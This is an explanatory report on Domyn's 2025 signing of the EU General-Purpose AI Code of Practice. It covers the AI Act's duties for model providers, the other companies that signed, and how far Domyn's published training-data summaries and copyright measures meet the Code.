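# Domyn's signing of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

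## The Code, the law behind it and Domyn before July 2025

Domyn is a company in Milan that builds large language models for banks, governments and heavy industry. On 16 July 2025 it announced that it would sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary set of commitments for companies whose AI models have a wide range of uses. The Code helps those companies meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission now lists Domyn as a signatory. At the time of the announcement, Domyn was a small developer of specialised models. Trabucchi's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge* reports that in June 2026 the Commission chose a Domyn-led consortium to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Both the Act and the Code set far more requirements for developers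 of the most powerful models than for other developers, so how much Domyn's signature commits it to do depends on whether its models are in that group.

### The company

Uljan Sharka founded Domyn in 2016 as iGenius and still runs it. In July 2024 iGenius launched Italia, an open-source language model for financial firms, according to a Bloomberg report that Domyn quotes on its website. The company became Domyn on 5 June 2025, a change it said reflected its mission to give businesses AI that they can own and govern (Domyn, 2025). Ownership is its main selling point. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*, names the buyers as banks, insurers, pharmaceutical companies, defence contractors and governments, which get access to the code and can train the models on their own data. Customers who build on a model need to know how its developer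 made it, and the AI Act requires the developer to share that information.

Domyn has raised a lot of money for a European AI company. In August 2026, Stanciuc put its financing at about $1.1 billion, about 90% of it debt, to expand Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy with close to 6,000 Nvidia chips. A month later, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) gave Domyn's recent valuation as $2 billion.

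Domyn is small by staff and revenue, though the figures are poor and none is audited. Its website gives an undated figure of "150+" team members. The company database GetLatka, in *iGenius revenue*, lists 209 employees for December 2024 and estimates annual revenue at about $20 million as of June 2024, but notes that iGenius has not published its revenue. Stanciuc, relying on trade reporting, puts annual recurring revenue in the tens of millions.

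They still allow a provisional answer on size class, which matters because the Code grants lighter procedures to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap companies (SMCs). Under the Commission's 2003 recommendation, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes an SMC as a company that exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Domyn is therefore probably an SME, or an SMC if its turnover has passed €50 million. The borrowed billion does not rule out either class, because a company with a very large balance sheet still qualifies if its turnover is low enough. The answer could change because the definitions also count the staff and sales of linked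 companies, and because Domyn, according to Stanciuc, is aiming for €1 billion of revenue within three years, far above the turnover limit for either class.

### Two tiers of duty in the AI Act

The Act places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. This applies even if the model is free, so an open-source release counts.

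Providers that sell only finished products also have these duties. The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a model is on the market even when its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available. The exception is for models used only in internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others. The use must leave people's rights unaffected, and the model must pose no systemic risk. Domyn supplies AI to other organisations, so it could hardly use this exception for its commercial models.

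Article 53 applies to every provider. The European Commission's overview, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists its main requirements: technical documentation, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a published summary of the content used to train the model. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* requires the documentation to cover training, testing and evaluation results, and requires the provider to keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises model providers.

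Article 55 adds to the duties in Article 53 for providers of models with systemic risk, the class the Act regulates most strictly. These providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce any systemic risks at Union level, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out. The Commission's overview also lists incident reporting, cybersecurity and a duty to notify the Commission that such a model exists.

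A model's classification depends mostly on two thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, though that figure is only indicative. The Act itself sets a legal presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model above that threshold can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold, so a developer planning a very large model cannot be sure it will stay the same.

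### What the Code contains and what a signature does

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They included model developers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups.

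The Code's three chapters, each with its own authors, follow the two tiers of the Act. The Transparency chapter, which includes a standard Model Documentation Form, and the Copyright chapter help providers comply with Article 53 and are open to all of them. The Safety and Security chapter helps with Article 55. The European Commission's main page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes that chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. No chapter covers the summary of training content, because the Commission has a separate mandatory template for it.

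To sign the Code, a senior executive or someone else with authority to bind the company completes a form and sends it to the AI Office. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years and invites signatories to sign any updated version, which suggests that a company's consent does not automatically extend to revisions.

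Signing gives the company an accepted way to prove that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. A provider may opt out of a chapter, but it then cannot rely on the Code to prove that it meets the duties covered by that chapter.

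A provider that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act. It has to show by other adequate means that it meets them, report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. The Commission also warns that it may send such providers more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they comply. This matters for a company of perhaps 200 people, because devising and defending its own compliance method takes lawyers and engineers that a small European developer may lack, unlike a large American laboratory.

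This protection is limited, because a code gives providers a way to show compliance but not a presumption of conformity, which would require the authorities to treat a company as compliant unless they could show otherwise. Article 55, as reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, reserves that presumption for companies that follow a harmonised European standard, and lets providers rely on a code only until such a standard appears. The EU's lawmakers restated the point in July 2026, in a recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Domyn's signature is therefore useful evidence in its favour, but the Commission can still find that it has broken the Act.

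Conversely, a signatory that falls short of the Code has not necessarily broken the law, since the duties that carry fines are those in the Act. The AI Office also said it would not necessarily treat signatories as in breach if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, but would regard them as acting in good faith and work with them.

### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

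The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, about two weeks after Domyn's announcement. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, on 2 August 2026, for models that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a developer with models from both periods has two deadlines.

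The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. Every provider with turnover below €500 million therefore faces the same €15 million ceiling, which is larger relative to turnover for smaller companies. If GetLatka's estimate of $20 million in annual revenue is roughly right, 3% of Domyn's turnover would be about $600,000, while the ceiling would be most of a year's revenue. The Commission can set a fine well below the maximum. According to Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The article does not specify how much such commitments count.

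The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement against model providers began. Its best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments did not change the 10^25 presumption, Articles 53 and 55, the fines in Article 101 or the dates for general-purpose models. The law firm DLA Piper also counted the rules for these models among the parts of the Act that remain in place.

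Some smaller changes do affect Domyn's position. The Act now contains its own definitions of SME and SMC. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act, and must instead assess whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result. The Omnibus also gave SMCs a lower cap on certain fines under Article 99, which concern AI systems and other operators' duties. The cap is the smaller of the percentage and the fixed amount, similar to the one SMEs already had. It does not apply to fines on model providers under Article 101.

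The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If Domyn sells a bank an application built on its own model, the AI Office may therefore supervise both. For a company of Domyn's size, the lower cap would apply to a fault in the application but not to a fault in the model.

### Domyn's part in writing the rules

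Domyn says it helped shape the Code it later signed. In its statement of 16 July, Domyn (2025) described itself as one of a smaller group of model providers in the drafting process and said it took part throughout the working sessions. It also said it supported several proposals, including the call for simpler procedures for SMEs, and that the final text reinforced this call.

The account is plausible, since the Commission confirms that model providers and small companies contributed, and the Code contains reliefs for smaller firms. But Domyn is the only source for it, and with more than 1,000 contributors, it would be hard to trace any passage to one of them. The claim is also fairly modest, since Domyn says only that it supported a proposal.

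Domyn also says it was one of 17 organisations in the task force supporting the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and that it contributed expertise in risk management. The process is an effort by seven large industrial democracies to agree on voluntary principles for developers of advanced AI. Developers use the framework, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to describe how they manage the risks of their systems. Here too, Domyn's own statement is the only evidence for its role. Membership of the task force would show an interest in how companies report on risk, but not that Domyn had submitted a report of its own.

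## Who signed, which chapters, and what Domyn said

### From 10 July to 1 August 2025

The finished Code appeared on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties for model providers began to apply. The AI Office asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August so that it would know who intended to follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

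Mistral, the French model developer, was the first leading company to commit. OpenAI was second, on 11 July, according to *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) by MLex, a regulatory news service. A week before committing, on 3 July, Mistral had joined Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and other European companies in an open letter calling for a two-year pause in the AI Act, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group, published the text and the names. The signers wanted the pause to cover the duties for general-purpose models too, partly because those duties were only weeks away and the Code had still not come out. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the letter, but Domyn is not among the signers. Mistral does not appear to have explained in public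 why it committed to the Code. The Code's publication answered one of the letter's complaints, which may be why Mistral committed so soon afterwards.

OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the Code in its current form. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company linked signing to a programme of data centres, school projects and start-up funds in Europe, and complained that regulation had too often been the focus of attention there. It also asked the EU to make compliance as simple as possible for European start-ups.

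Domyn announced its decision on 16 July, the day before the AI Office invited providers to sign (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025), so it was announcing an intention to sign.

On 18 July, Meta refused to sign. Foo (2025), in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, quoted Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who argued that the Code created legal uncertainties, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back both advanced models in Europe and the companies that build on them. He said a group of 45 European companies shared these concerns, apparently meaning the signers of the 3 July letter, which would include Mistral. Meta could have signed only part of the Code, since the Commission had already clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign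 EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) pointed out. Both articles named Mistral and OpenAI as having committed, and neither mentioned Domyn, whose announcement was two days old.

Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It gave a reason specific to the safety chapter, which requires developers of the most advanced models to write down how they assess and limit severe risks. Anthropic had published such a document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, nearly two years earlier. It wanted the Code to stay flexible because developers were still working out how best to assess these risks.

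The German company Aleph Alpha announced its signature on 29 July. In *A Signature and a Stance*, the company said it had helped to shape the Code at the AI Office's invitation, and it praised the emphasis on openness towards public authorities and the companies that build on a model. It also welcomed enforcement through dialogue and obligations that grow with a provider's size.

The remaining American companies decided in the last three days and were less enthusiastic. On 30 July, Google warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm model development in Europe. Microsoft committed on 31 July. Its European government affairs chief, Nanna-Louise Linde, said that Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models and support European AI, but that the Act was complex and would benefit from simplification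 (CIO Dive, 2025).

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said the same day that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It supported the safety provisions but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

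On 1 August the Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool and published the first list of signatories. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### Domyn's reasons

Domyn set no conditions and raised no objections, unlike OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It mainly argued that the Code's principles of transparency, copyright compliance and safety were "already embedded" in how it designs, deploys and governs AI, particularly for finance, government and advanced manufacturing, where customers insist on legal compliance.

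Domyn named no policy, test or publication to support this claim. OpenAI and Anthropic also said that the Code reflected their existing practice, but they cited documents that outsiders could compare with it. Anthropic cited its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it decides whether an advanced model is safe to release, and the reports it publishes with major models. The comparison is a little unfair to Domyn, because much of that material concerns dangers from the most advanced models, and Domyn was presenting itself as a different kind of company. A copyright policy or a full account of one model's training would have served the same purpose, but the announcement cited neither.

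Domyn had a commercial reason to sign. A bank or ministry that buys a model has to check that the supplier complies with the law, and the supplier's signature on a code that the Commission accepts makes that easier. Domyn did not say this outright, but it said signing reinforced its commitment to "trustworthy, transparent, and responsible AI solutions" for the regulated industries it sells to.

Domyn described itself as a "specialized, agile innovator" that had brought a different perspective to the drafting. It connected this with what it calls Composite AI, which combines many specialised components. The description fitted Domyn better in July 2025 than eleven months later, when the Commission chose it to lead work on a much larger model.

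Domyn had supported a call for simpler SME procedures, and it also listed some of the results. Smaller companies may put less detail in their Model Reports, have one person instead of a committee oversee systemic risk management, and ask the AI Office for help with certain measures. The first two belong to the Safety and Security chapter and matter only to providers that follow it. Domyn may have expected to need them one day, or it may equally have picked the clearest examples of relief for small companies in the final text, whether or not they applied to it.

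Mistral also wanted lighter rules, but it publicly asked the Commission to delay them, whereas Domyn says it argued for simpler procedures within the Code. Domyn's position was therefore closer to that of Aleph Alpha, another European company that sells to businesses and public bodies, took part in the drafting and praised the allowances for size. OpenAI also called for simpler compliance for small companies, but Domyn, unlike OpenAI, could use that relief itself.

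Domyn did not complain about the copyright provisions, which troubled Google and xAI. One possible reason is that it had less to lose from rules on collecting text from the web. It later stated that it had not crawled the web itself for its model Domyn Large and had relied on public datasets that others had compiled.

### Which chapters Domyn signed

Domyn's announcement shows only that it intended to sign. The European Commission's first list of signatories, which includes Domyn, is better evidence that it did. In a copy of the page dated 4 August 2025, the Commission explained that it was adding names as it confirmed signatures. It lists only companies that agree to appear. Domyn's entry therefore indicates that the AI Office had its signed form by the start of August.

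Domyn has since confirmed that it signed. In its summary of the data used to train Domyn Large, last updated on 19 March 2026, Domyn (2026) wrote, "We are a Signatory to the Code of Practice".

It is harder to establish which chapters Domyn signed. The Commission adds a note for only one company, explaining that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. A reader could easily conclude from this that every other company signed all three chapters.

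Aleph Alpha's case gives reason to doubt that conclusion. In *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the company told the AI Office on 28 July that it intended to sign. It would endorse the Transparency and Copyright chapters but not the one on systemic risk, because it had moved from building frontier models to business products, some based on other developers' models. Three days after that report, the Commission listed Aleph Alpha without a note.

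The Commission probably adds a note only where a company has left out a chapter that covers duties it has, though it has not said so. Under the Commission's rules on signing, a provider that is not developing a model with systemic risk, and does not intend to, "may optionally sign" the Safety and Security chapter. If it does, the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. Such a provider loses nothing by leaving the chapter out, since it has no duties under Article 55. xAI, by contrast, left out two chapters about duties that every provider has. Aleph Alpha might instead have changed its mind in those three days, but the rules make this seem less likely.

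On that reading, Domyn's entry is good evidence that it signed the Transparency and Copyright chapters, because the Commission would otherwise have had reason to add a note like xAI's. The entry is almost no evidence about the Safety and Security chapter, because it would look the same whether Domyn had signed that chapter voluntarily or had planned to leave it out, as Aleph Alpha reportedly did.

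Domyn's own statements do not establish which chapters it signed. In its training-data summary, Domyn describes the Code as including commitments to respect rights reservations, the opt-outs by which copyright holders refuse text and data mining. Those commitments are in the Copyright chapter, so the passage supports the view that Domyn signed that chapter, but it does not mention the others. A statement that a company signed the Code does not mean that it signed every chapter. For example, Körner wrote in *Transparency as One Pillar of Sovereign AI* in 2026 that Aleph Alpha had signed the Code the year before, without mentioning any chapter it had left out.

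The July 2025 announcement, however, is weak evidence that Domyn planned to sign the safety chapter. Domyn said it already followed the Code's principles on all three subjects, and it took most of its examples of relief for small companies from the safety chapter, which would have been an odd choice if it planned to leave that chapter out. But the announcement was a general endorsement written before the AI Office invited signatures, and Domyn did not say which chapters it would sign.

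The signed form, or a clear statement from Domyn or the AI Office, would settle whether Domyn signed the third chapter. Until then, the safest description is that Domyn signed at least the two chapters that apply to every provider. Even if the form did include the third, Domyn would have named the specific models covered, following the Commission's rule, so its 2025 signature would not automatically extend the chapter to every model it built later.

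### The list since August 2025

The first list had 26 names, with xAI in a separate note below. In *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Kroet highlighted Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The list also included many organisations not widely thought of as model developers.

By 17 April 2026 the European Commission's page listed 28 signatories. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, had joined, although its co-founder Robin Rombach had signed the letter in favour of a pause. The French software company LINAGORA had also joined. Re-AuditIA, which was on the original list, had gone, and re-inventa had appeared, perhaps because the organisation had changed its name.

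By 1 August 2026, the European Commission's list had shrunk to 21 names. Eight had disappeared since April: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was new. The Commission's page had the same 21 names on 9 September 2026, with xAI still in a separate note.

The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. Some of the eight may have withdrawn, or remained signatories but declined to be listed publicly. The AI Office may also have removed organisations that do not provide general-purpose models. That would fit the facts that none of the eight is a well-known model developer, that every large company stayed, and that the names were removed in the months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In the same period, the Commission added a mention of a Signatory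 Taskforce to its page. The AI Office chairs this group, through which signatories try to apply the Code consistently. The AI Office would have had good reason to check who belonged on the list, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Domyn's name was on all four versions. Because a company can leave at any time, Domyn's presence in September 2026 is evidence that it had kept its commitment for more than a year, including the first weeks of enforcement and the three months after the Commission chose Domyn's consortium.

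Two other Italian companies, Almawave and Fastweb, have also been on the list throughout. Almawave develops language technology, and Fastweb is a telecoms operator that has moved into AI. The Commission attached no note to either entry, so both leave the same uncertainty about the safety chapter as Domyn's. The uncertainty matters more for Domyn because it leads the consortium that is to build the much larger model.

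## Transparency and copyright: what Domyn owes and what it has published

The Transparency chapter has three measures and the Copyright chapter has five. Two Domyn models illustrate what these measures require. Domyn Large has 260 billion parameters and went on the EU market on 20 March 2026 under Domyn's own licence. Domyn Small has 10 billion parameters and followed on 12 May under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Domyn has published a summary of each model's training content.

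### Documentation for authorities and customers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires a signatory to have its documentation ready when it puts a model on the market. The signatory may use the Model Documentation Form or record the same information in another way. It must update the record when the facts change, protect it from unintended alteration, and keep old versions for ten years after the model's launch, which means until March 2036 for Domyn Large.

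The form specifies which information is meant for the AI Office, for national authorities, and for companies that build AI systems on the model. Domyn should give those companies the model's architecture, intended uses, hardware needs and general types of training data without waiting for a request. The companies do not receive the training compute and energy figures, or the account of how Domyn obtained its data. The AI Office and national authorities receive their information only when the AI Office requests it, and the AI Office must give a legal basis and request only what it strictly needs. The level of detail also varies. For example, the AI Office gets training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude.

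A company building on the model can ask the signatory for further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. The signatory has 14 days to answer, barring exceptional circumstances, and may protect its trade secrets. A dissatisfied company can complain to the AI Office, though not anonymously, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*.

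Filling in the form is manageable for a company of about 200 people, since the recommended lengths of its written answers total only about 3,000 words. Keeping the records behind it is harder. Engineers have to log energy use, hardware time and the reasons for design choices during training, because they may not be able to reconstruct them later. The 14-day limit could also be demanding, since regulated customers are likely to ask detailed questions.

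Outsiders cannot check most of this because the documentation is confidential, but signatories must publish contact details for requesting it. On its product page for Domyn Large, Domyn describes the model as compliant with the Act and the Code but gives no address for documentation requests. The training-data summary gives a general legal address, which might work for such requests. Domyn has also published a model card, a short technical description for users, in Microsoft's Azure catalogue. It contains some of the same information as the form, including intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of data used in the later stages of training.

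### What the MIT licence changes

The three documentation measures do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence, unless it poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption under Article 53(2) of the Act, the provider must also publish the model's weights (its parameters) and information about its architecture and use.

Domyn Small appears to meet these conditions. Domyn has put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and *Domyn-Small*, a technical report by its engineers Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues, describes the architecture and training. Domyn therefore does not have to keep a documentation file for this model or answer customers within 14 days. The exemption may save little work, because customers would probably want the information anyway and the report already contains much of it.

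Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) confirms that the exemption does not cover the summary of training content or the copyright policy, which providers need for every general-purpose model. The Copyright chapter makes one allowance for open models. Providers normally have to ban copyright-infringing uses in their terms, but an open-source licence cannot restrict use in that way. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for wider access to knowledge, pointed out that the final Code kept an exception for open-source providers, who only have to alert users in the model's documentation that such uses are prohibited.

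Domyn Large does not qualify for the exemption, although its licence is free of charge and permits commercial use. The licence forbids users to modify or redistribute the model without written consent, or to train competing models with it (Domyn, 2026). All eight measures are therefore relevant to Domyn Large, although two apply only if Domyn uses web crawlers.

### The five copyright measures

The first copyright measure requires a signatory to set out its copyright policy in a single document, apply it to all its general-purpose models and make particular staff responsible for it. The European Commission's text encourages but does not require signatories to publish a summary. Domyn does not appear to have published either the policy or a summary, so outsiders cannot confirm that the policy exists or judge how thorough it is.

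Two measures concern web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. A signatory's crawlers must not bypass paywalls, and must avoid sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, large-scale infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, and other widely accepted machine-readable opt-outs. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and offer rights holders automatic notice of changes. In December 2025 the Commission was still consulting on which other opt-out protocols signatories should respect, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). A small company with its own crawler would have to keep updating it as that list developed.

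Under the fourth measure, signatories must take proportionate technical steps to stop a model from reproducing protected training text in an infringing way, and must prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Domyn's licence for Domyn Large bans "illegal content" and requires users to comply with applicable law. These terms arguably cover copyright infringement, but the Code's wording seems to require a licence to name it as a prohibited use, and Domyn's does not. A short amendment would remove the doubt. Neither the licence nor the model card describes a safeguard against reproducing training text. For Domyn Small, Angarano and colleagues report removing near-duplicate documents partly to reduce memorisation, which should make such copying less likely.

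The last measure requires a contact point for rights holders and a way for them to complain electronically. Domyn (2026) provides both in the model card for Domyn Large, giving the address copyright@domyn.com and inviting complaints about any breach of "our commitments under the Copyright Chapter of the GPAI Code of Practice". The passage closely follows the Code's wording and is the clearest public sign that Domyn has acted on its signature. It also directly confirms that Domyn signed the Copyright chapter, which the Commission's list only implied.

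Under the chapter, measures requiring proportionate effort should take account of a provider's size, but small companies are not exempt from any of the five measures. Domyn's continuing work is mainly to maintain the policy and answer complaints. Each complaint could be difficult to answer, since someone would have to trace a work through datasets containing trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

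### What went into Domyn Large

According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the public summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed and help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. For example, it should list the main datasets.

In its summary for Domyn Large, Domyn reports 11.1 trillion tokens of text and no images, audio or video. It names four main public datasets:

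- DCLM, which Domyn misspells as "DCML", a filtered collection of web pages
- The Stack v2, a collection of source code
- HPLT, a multilingual web collection
- FineWeb-2, another multilingual web collection

Domyn also used scientific papers, Wikipedia and synthetic text, which is text written by other models. It names three models it used to produce synthetic data: its own Colosseum 355B, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B. It says that it used no private datasets or user data, and that it did not crawl the web or have anyone else do so for it.

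The summary is specific enough to be useful, but parts of it are hard to reconcile. Domyn gives September 2024 as the model's knowledge cut-off but dates FineWeb-2 to September 2025, and the model card gives January 2024 for the training data. These dates may refer to different things, such as when the text was written and when Domyn downloaded it, but Domyn does not explain them. Domyn also describes 5–6 trillion tokens of "remaining" data, then says that much of it came from the same four datasets, so readers cannot work out how much text came from each source.

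A more serious gap concerns Dolma, a large open dataset from the American research institute Ai2. Domyn mentions Dolma when it discusses the regional balance of its data, but leaves it out of the list of sources. The mention does not appear to be a slip, because Angarano and colleagues state that Domyn Small's second stage of pre-training used the same data mix as Domyn Large, and DCLM and Dolma together supplied most of the ordinary-language text in that mix. The summary for Domyn Large therefore seems to omit one of the model's main web sources from the list where a publisher would look for it.

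### Text that other people crawled

The two crawling measures apply to signatories that "use web-crawlers or have such web-crawlers used on their behalf". If Domyn's account is correct, neither measure covers the web text in Domyn Large, because the datasets' creators had collected it for general use. This saves Domyn much work, but it means Domyn relies on how other organisations treated opt-outs.

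Domyn still has legal duties over this text. The Commission states in the Copyright chapter that the crawling commitment does not affect how copyright law applies when signatories use content crawled by third parties. EU law allows commercial text and data mining only where the miner has lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. The AI Act also requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting those opt-outs, whether or not they run a crawler. The Code gives Domyn little guidance on how to do this with a ready-made dataset. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reported that lawyers at William Fry criticised the lack of safeguards for third-party data. A signatory could therefore follow both crawling measures and still train on text whose owner had opted out.

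Domyn says that did not happen. It says all its open datasets were collected with "web crawlers that honor machine-readable opt-out signals", but cites no evidence. The claim is also too broad, since Wikipedia supplies its text as downloadable files, which don't require a crawler.

Domyn describes DCLM and Dolma as derived from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) drew attention to a report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl had ignored paywalls and blocks. If that report is right, Domyn's assurance is wrong for at least some of its web text. Even a crawler that always obeyed robots.txt would miss opt-outs that owners added after its visit or expressed in a form it could not read.

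Domyn says it also applies its own filters. It blocks listed sites, uses classifiers to detect protected content, and looks for phrases such as "All rights reserved", excluding documents that score above a threshold. These are poor tests for an opt-out, because copyright protects most original writing even without a notice, and a notice does not necessarily opt a work out of data mining. Angarano and colleagues make the stronger claim that a final filtering step for Italia 10B, the model from which Domyn built Domyn Small, enforced compliance with robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs. They do not explain how this step worked, or whether it used the opt-outs in force when the pages were crawled or those in force when Domyn trained the model.

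Signatories could use the Signatory Taskforce, which began on 30 January 2026, to try to agree on what checks to make on other people's datasets. Domyn is listed as a signatory, but this does not show that it takes part in the Taskforce.

### The Domyn Small summary

Two months later, Domyn improved on several points in its summary for Domyn Small. The new summary gives copyright@domyn.com as the address for removal requests, whereas the earlier one mentioned a public feedback channel without saying how to reach it. It also says that removal affects only "subsequent model iterations", so a successful request would not change the model already on the market. Domyn lists Dolma among the web datasets whose safeguards it describes, adds a step for removing personal information, and says it kept only code files with an explicit permissive licence. The summary's total of 9.5 trillion tokens matches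 the technical report, which gives about 9 trillion for Italia 10B and 503 billion for the second stage.

Domyn still gives FineWeb-2 a date a year after the stated cut-off and repeats the unsupported claim about crawlers. It also adds a dataset, Pile Uncopyrighted, that does not appear in the summary for Domyn Large. Angarano and colleagues list books and news among the ingredients of Italia 10B, but Domyn's summary does not identify a separate source for either. Some of this material may have come from Pile Uncopyrighted or the web collections.

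Italia 10B's data makes up about 95% of the total, but the technical report gives only percentages for broad categories of it, "rather than source-level provenance". The report is much more detailed about the second stage and names the main datasets. Domyn's AI engineering manager, Martin Cimmino, told Ai2 (2026), "Any person can go look at exactly what the model saw." That is not true of the model as a whole, though it may be a fair description of Dolma and of Dolci, an Ai2 dataset that Domyn used later in training. An outsider could download most of the named datasets but could not determine which documents Domyn selected from them.

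### How Domyn's summary compares with others

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries using the method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, a conference paper by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026). The lab's *Methodology* lists 242 checks, each weighted from 1 to 25 by importance. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find, understand and act on it. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, so small differences in score mean little.

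The following grades come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* table as it stood on 2 December 2026.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha | 1 | A+ | C+ |
| Domyn | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Fastweb | 1 | C | C+ |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |

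Domyn Large was one of ten entries, out of 64, with at least a B+ in both columns. Pleias, a French developer, did better, while Aleph Alpha's information was clearer but harder for rights holders to use. The lab thought three models from Almawave, the Italian signatory, needed summaries, but it could not find any. The lab had not listed Domyn Small as graded, awaiting a grade or missing.

Domyn's simpler data sources probably helped its grade. Providers that crawl the web have to describe their crawlers and the sites they visited, and many do this badly. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives Mistral's summaries about 40% for both transparency and usefulness in the section on crawled data. Domyn only had to state that it had not crawled anything, and the lab gave it no usefulness score there. Domyn did name its public datasets, though, and OpenAI and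 Google scored very low for usefulness in that section.

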